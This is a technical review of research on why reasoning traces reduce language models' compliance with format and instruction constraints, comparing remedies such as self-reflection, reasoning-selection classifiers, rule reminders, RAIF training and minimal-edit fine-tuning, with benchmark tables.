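Thinking did not prevent the loss of quality when models wrote in LaTeX. Lee and colleagues asked models for 500 pieces of writing and had GPT-5.2 judge the quality, once with the LaTeX markup and once without it. Removing the markup hardly changed the scores, so the judge wasn't simply penalizing the markup. The table shows how many percentage points lower quality was in LaTeX, with the markup left in, than in free text at the same thinking setting.

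| Model | One call, thinking off | Two calls, thinking off | One call, thinking on | Two calls, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −6.8 | −0.5 | −8.4 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | −13.7 | −6.1 | −11.9 | −4.1 |
| SmolLM3-3B | −6.8 | −4.2 | −6.5 | −12.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | −4.8 | −1.5 | −7.9 | −1.1 |

Using separate calls for reasoning and formatting usually helped, but thinking within a single call left a large gap between free-text and formatted results, and sometimes widened it. With thinking on, GPT-5-nano's LaTeX results improved, but its free-text results improved more.

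A likely reason is that a trace for a mathematics problem can contain the complete solution, which the model then only has to copy into the format. A trace for an essay is more often a plan, so the model still has to write the text inside the markup. With two calls, it has a finished draft to convert in the second. Lee and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they found that models rarely plan the format in their traces, where at most 3% of sentences contained words such as "JSON" or "structure".

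### Schema enforcement and the thinking block

Developers don't always have to separate reasoning from formatted output themselves. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, Claude's API enforces the schema only on Claude's direct output, not on the thinking block, so Claude can think freely before it writes the structured response. This also means developers can't use the setting to force the thinking itself into JSON. Anthropic described the same scope when it launched the feature in November 2025.

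The API automatically adds a system prompt that explains the required format, so a developer can't use constrained decoding without also risking any loss of accuracy that comes from requesting the format. This matters less for Claude than it would for the open models, since Haiku 4.5 lost no accuracy in Lee and colleagues' test.

Anthropic lists exceptions to the guarantee of valid JSON. A refusal takes precedence over the schema, an output that reaches the token limit may be incomplete, and a value from a fixed list can come back with different capitalization. The schema also can't set a minimum or maximum text length, so planning constraints such as a word limit still depend on the model.

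Long reasoning traces make incomplete JSON more likely because Claude's thinking tokens also count toward the output limit. But according to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*, Claude Opus 5 occasionally writes thinking tags into its visible text when thinking is switched off, and instructions not to reason make this more common.

Some settings remove the thinking phase without notice. If a developer forces Claude to call a tool, the response starts with the call and contains no thinking block. Fan's results show that forcing a call can greatly reduce accuracy, at least in a model without built-in thinking. GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of the hard mathematics problems with a CoT prompt but only 10% when it had to submit its answer through a forced call, where it almost never wrote any reasoning first.

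Adding a reasoning field to the schema, as both Fan and Lee et al. did, is no longer a safe alternative on Claude. Anthropic warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may lead to a refusal, which may not match the schema. It recommends asking for a short explanation instead. For hard problems, the thinking block is the better place for step-by-step reasoning.

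## Tested ways to reduce violations

Constrained decoding and formatting the answer after the reasoning mainly help with syntax such as JSON, and do little for rules such as a word limit. Researchers have also tried changing the prompt, having the model check its answer, switching reasoning off for some requests, and further training. Most of these remedies reduce violations compared with CoT prompting, but far fewer do so compared with letting the model answer without reasoning.

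### Four remedies for CoT prompting

Li and colleagues tested four remedies on IFEval and ComplexBench:

- Worked examples: the CoT prompt includes typical failures with corrected answers, four for IFEval and three for ComplexBench.
- Self-reflection: a second call shows the model the instruction, its reasoning and its answer. The model states whether the answer meets every constraint, then repeats it unchanged or revises it.
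- Self-selection: the model reads the instruction and replies YES or NO to whether reasoning would help. It then answers with the CoT prompt or directly.
- Classifier selection: a separately trained model makes that choice.

The table gives IFEval scores (instruction-level loose accuracy, in percent) for six models and the average over the 13 models with printed results.

| Model | Direct answer | CoT | Worked examples | Self-reflection | Self-selection | Classifier |
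|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 92.1 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 44.5 | 84.3 | 77.3 | 83.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 36.8 | 65.1 | 59.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 57.7 | 63.4 | 74.3 | 59.7 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.0 | 40.7 | 13.1 | 34.9 | 45.7 | 47.5 |
| Average of 13 | 63.8 | 58.2 | 49.3 | 62.4 | 57.5 | 63.1 |

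Li and colleagues report every gain relative to CoT. Across the 13 models, the classifier averaged 4.9 points above CoT but 0.7 below direct answers, and it beat direct answers in only three models. Llama 3 8B, for example, scored 59.0% with CoT, 69.7% with the classifier, and 75.2% with direct answers, which require no classifier training.

Self-reflection after reasoning beat direct answers in seven models. Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.3%, almost 11 points above its direct score, so the second call did more than undo the harm from reasoning. A second call might have helped direct answers just as much, but Li and colleagues didn't test that. Their comparison gives a model two attempts when it reasons and one when it answers directly.

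The effect of self-reflection also depends on the model. It lowered the scores of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B by 5 to 6 points compared with CoT, probably because, as Li and colleagues suggest, weak models evaluate their own output poorly.

With worked examples, the average fell by 9 points and five models lost more than 20, so the results don't support the paper's description of the effect as a modest improvement. The order of the prompt may be the cause. The user's request comes before the solved examples, so the last request the model reads is from an example, and some models may have answered that one instead. Moving the examples to the top of the prompt would be an easy way to test this.

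With self-selection, three of the Llama models scored exactly the same as with CoT, presumably because they replied YES nearly every time. Mixtral's score fell to 33.1%, compared with 53.0% when it always answered directly and 56.4% when it always reasoned. Bad choices alone probably can't explain such a low score. Perhaps Mixtral didn't reply with a bare YES or NO and the program mishandled the reply, in which case a format violation caused the remedy to fail.

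### ComplexBench reverses the ranking

| Model | Direct answer | CoT | Worked examples | Self-reflection | Self-selection | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.2 | 71.1 | 66.0 | 65.2 | 71.4 | 71.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.8 | 67.0 | 67.4 | 67.8 | 69.6 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.8 | 54.9 | 54.7 | 49.1 | 55.4 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36.0 | 26.0 | 19.7 | 23.7 | 36.2 | 35.8 |

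On ComplexBench, self-reflection lowered the scores of 10 of 14 models. A revision that fixes one part of a long answer can break another, and the benchmark's dependency rule then lowers the score further.

Both selection methods beat CoT on ComplexBench, and Li and colleagues recommend them for complex instructions. But for at least 11 models, both methods scored within one point of direct answering. The simplest explanation is that the methods mostly skipped CoT. That is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' finding that models select reasoning too often. The share of requests that each method sent to CoT would show whether the explanation is right.

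### What the classifier may have learned

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict, from the instruction alone, whether a model's CoT answer would satisfy more constraints than its direct answer. They trained a separate classifier for each target model, using comparisons of that model's CoT and direct answers on half of the benchmark's prompts. Accuracy on validation prompts was typically between 75% and 92%.

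That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because ties make 0 the right label for most prompts. If CoT improved one answer in ten, a classifier that always rejected reasoning would be 90% accurate. It would also match the direct scores exactly, so it would appear to recover everything CoT had lost. Li and colleagues don't report this baseline.

The best evidence that a classifier can learn more than this comes from Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 5 points higher with selection than with direct answering. However, the score with selection was measured on the half of IFEval not used for training, about 270 prompts. Li and colleagues don't say whether the direct and CoT scores cover the same half, and a model could easily score a few points higher on one half than on the whole benchmark.

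The training and test halves also use the same 25 instruction types. A classifier can learn that CoT reduces compliance with a "no commas" rule and then meet the same rule in the test, so the results give little evidence of how it would handle a company's own instructions. Compute is also a concern, because the classifier has 7 billion parameters, more than several of the models it was choosing for.

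The labels don't reflect whether an answer is correct, so the classifier could switch off reasoning on a problem that needs it. More recent methods for choosing when to reason tend to consider correctness but not format. *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026), for example, bases the choice on whether a model solves a problem with and without reasoning. *Learning When to Think* (2026) warns that models trained to choose often collapse into a single mode, because a mode with a slight advantage gets more use and therefore more reward. A developer who needs correct answers in a fixed format would have to reward both correctness and format.

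### Repeating the rule after the reasoning

Fu and colleagues left reasoning enabled and added the word "Wait", followed by the original constraints, at the end of the trace so that the format rule would be closer to the answer. On MathIF, this raised compliance but lowered the number of correct solutions.

| Model | All constraints met (%) | Correct solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43.8 → 59.3 | 70.0 → 63.8 |
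| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.1 → 21.7 | 31.7 → 22.4 |

Qwen3-32B met all the constraints on 65 more prompts but solved 26 fewer problems. Fu and colleagues don't report how many answers were both correct and compliant in this test, so it is unclear whether the change was a net improvement. If correctness and compliance were independent, the share of answers with both would rise from about 31% to 38% for Qwen3-32B and fall from 5.4% to 4.8% for the small model. For a third model, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, partial-credit compliance rose by less than a point, while correct solutions fell from 51.9% to 30.0%. Fu and colleagues call the loss of correct solutions "modest", which is accurate only for the largest model.

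The test did not include a run that added "Wait" without repeating the rule. Adding "Wait" several times had already lowered the small model's compliance, so the reminder itself may raise compliance by more than the net gain. The interruption, rather than the reminder, could equally have spoiled the solutions.

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* inserts guidance at the start of the reasoning trace and reports consistent IFEval gains, both with an ordinary prompt and with one that already contained a reminder. Inserting text into a trace requires control over generation, which developers have with open models but usually not with commercial APIs.

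### Training models to reason about instructions

Qin, Li and colleagues started from the same problem in *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025). CoT prompting lowered the IFEval scores of all four ordinary models they tested by 3 to 17 points, which independently supports Li and colleagues' main result.

They attribute the problem to shallow reasoning. Models tend to paraphrase the instruction and then answer, without working out how its parts fit together. A mathematics problem requires intermediate steps, but a model can write a letter without them, so it has little need to develop useful reasoning about the letter's format.

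Their method, RAIF, uses reinforcement learning to change this:

1. A language model and a set of templates add constraints to ordinary requests. Each constraint comes with a test, either a program or a question for a judge model.
2. The model makes several attempts at each request, with its reasoning and answer in separate tags. An attempt earns +1 for correct tags and −1 otherwise.
3. The answer earns +2 if it meets every constraint, −2 if it meets none, and otherwise the fraction it meets. With three constraints and correct tags, meeting two earns 1.67 in total and meeting all three earns 3.
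4. The model also answers with an empty reasoning block. If all the reasoned attempts do worse than these answers, training skips the request.
5. The model also learns to imitate expert responses, so that it doesn't satisfy the constraints with awkward or incoherent text.

Only the fourth step, not the reward, measures how much the reasoning helped. Its formula compares the best attempt with reasoning to the worst attempt without it. This test is easy to pass, so it mainly excludes requests on which reasoning clearly fails.

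The headline result is a gain of 11.74 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, averaged over seven instruction-following benchmarks. Unlike Li and colleagues, Qin and colleagues measure the gain against direct answers. The IFEval column, though, looks very different:

| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Seven-benchmark average | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 50.61 | 45.28 |
| CoT prompt | 38.81 | 28.65 |
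| Fine-tuned on good responses | 59.67 | 65.61 |
| RAIF | 62.35 | 44.91 |

RAIF eliminated the drop in IFEval score caused by CoT, but the model still did no better than when it answered directly. Ordinary fine-tuning on good responses raised the IFEval score by 20 points. RAIF's gains were on the other benchmarks, including 13 points on ComplexBench, so it seems to help more with instructions that have many connected parts than with simple format rules.

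The average gain also nearly disappeared in larger models, at 0.85 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.10 for Ministral-8B. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 67.01 to 4.06, so the recipe isn't safe to apply without checking the result.

Models that already reasoned before training improved more on IFEval. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, for example, rose from 36.04% to 57.67%. But Qin and colleagues note that these models' original outputs contained both the reasoning trace and the answer. If the checker read both, some of the gain comes from how the outputs were scored.

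Other methods target instruction-following in general. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) reuses failed attempts by rewriting the instruction to match the constraints they did satisfy, so the model can still learn when complete successes are rare. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses written rubrics and a model that checks responses against them for training, and reports a gain of 6.7 points on its own benchmark. *RAIN-Merging* (2026) avoids retraining by merging models in a way that preserves the reasoning model's thinking format.

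### Correcting a few tokens at a time

Compliance has improved most for instructions about the reasoning trace itself. In ReasonIF, Kwon and colleagues rewrote GPT-OSS-20B's traces to obey the rules and fine-tuned the model on 238 of them. Compliance in the trace rose from 11% to 27%, while accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. Training on another 715 examples raised compliance to 44% but cut accuracy to 68%.

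A year later, *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reported 97% on the same benchmark with Qwen3-32B. The method finds the first place where a trace breaks the rule. An editor, either a script or GPT-5, replaces as little text as possible there, and the model continues from the corrected text. This repeats until the trace complies. The model is then trained only on the replacements, which average fewer than two tokens each.

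The table compares this with other ways of training the same model. One of the new instructions is to organise the reasoning into labelled sections. The last column gives results on mathematics without any rule about the reasoning trace.

| Training | ReasonIF (%) | New instructions (%) | Olympiad problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 2 | 61 |
| Imitating GPT-5's responses | 92 | 63 | 43 |
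| Imitating its own corrected traces | 40 | 5 | 61 |
| Reinforcement learning on compliance | 64 | 30 | 60 |
| Edits from a fixed set of traces | 87 | 68 | 57 |
| Edits renewed during training | 97 | 34 | 59 |

The third and fifth rows use the same corrected traces, so the increase from 40% to 87% is good evidence that training on the corrections alone helps. The 97% is less general than it looks, because the model with that score followed only 34% of the new instructions, half as many as the model trained on a fixed set.

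Yakovleva and colleagues also tested whether a trained procedure improves the final answer. They trained Qwen3-32B to draft a response in its reasoning, check it against the constraint and revise it if necessary. Training covered three IFEval constraint types: forbidden words, all capitals, and the frequency of words in capitals. On prompts with a single constraint of one of these types, accuracy rose from 85% to 96%. On other types it fell from 93% to 91%, which could be due to chance.

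The weak point was the review step, in which the model flagged and revised only 18% of the 631 drafts that broke a rule. Of those revisions, 62% worked, so about 70 drafts were fixed. If a program had flagged all 631 and revisions had worked equally often, about 390 would have been fixed. That estimate is optimistic, since the errors a model misses may also be harder for it to repair, but it suggests that developers should use a program to check drafts wherever possible.

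Feedback from a checker isn't always enough to fix violations. Kwon and colleagues told models that their reasoning traces had broken the instruction, without identifying the error, and let them try again. Compliance rose by 16.6 percentage points on average but stayed below 45% for every model. Some of the gain came from models reasoning less the second time, which satisfied the word limits.

### Choosing a remedy by the violation

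| Remedy | Work per request | Preparation | Most plausible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | Longer prompt | A few corrected answers | An unfamiliar layout, with a strong model |
| Self-reflection | A second call | None | Visible slips in a short answer |
| Self-selection | A short extra call | None | Violations that reasoning causes |
| Classifier selection | A classifier run | Labelled outputs and training for each model | Violations that reasoning causes |
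| Repeating the rule | A slightly longer trace | Control over the trace | Rules that fade during long reasoning |
| RAIF | A reasoning trace | Reinforcement learning with checkers | Instructions with connected parts |
| Training on edits | None | An editor and training | Rules about the trace itself |

Turning reasoning off may reduce violations of rules about commas, capitals and closing phrases, where Senthil Kumar found that reasoning hurt, but it would probably increase violations of rules about letter counts and word totals. A developer could turn reasoning off for the first kind of rule and on for the second without needing a classifier, though nobody seems to have tested this. This approach wouldn't work for a request that combines both kinds, such as 300 words without a comma. For those requests, a program that counts the words, finds the commas and returns the exact errors to the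 model looks more promising.
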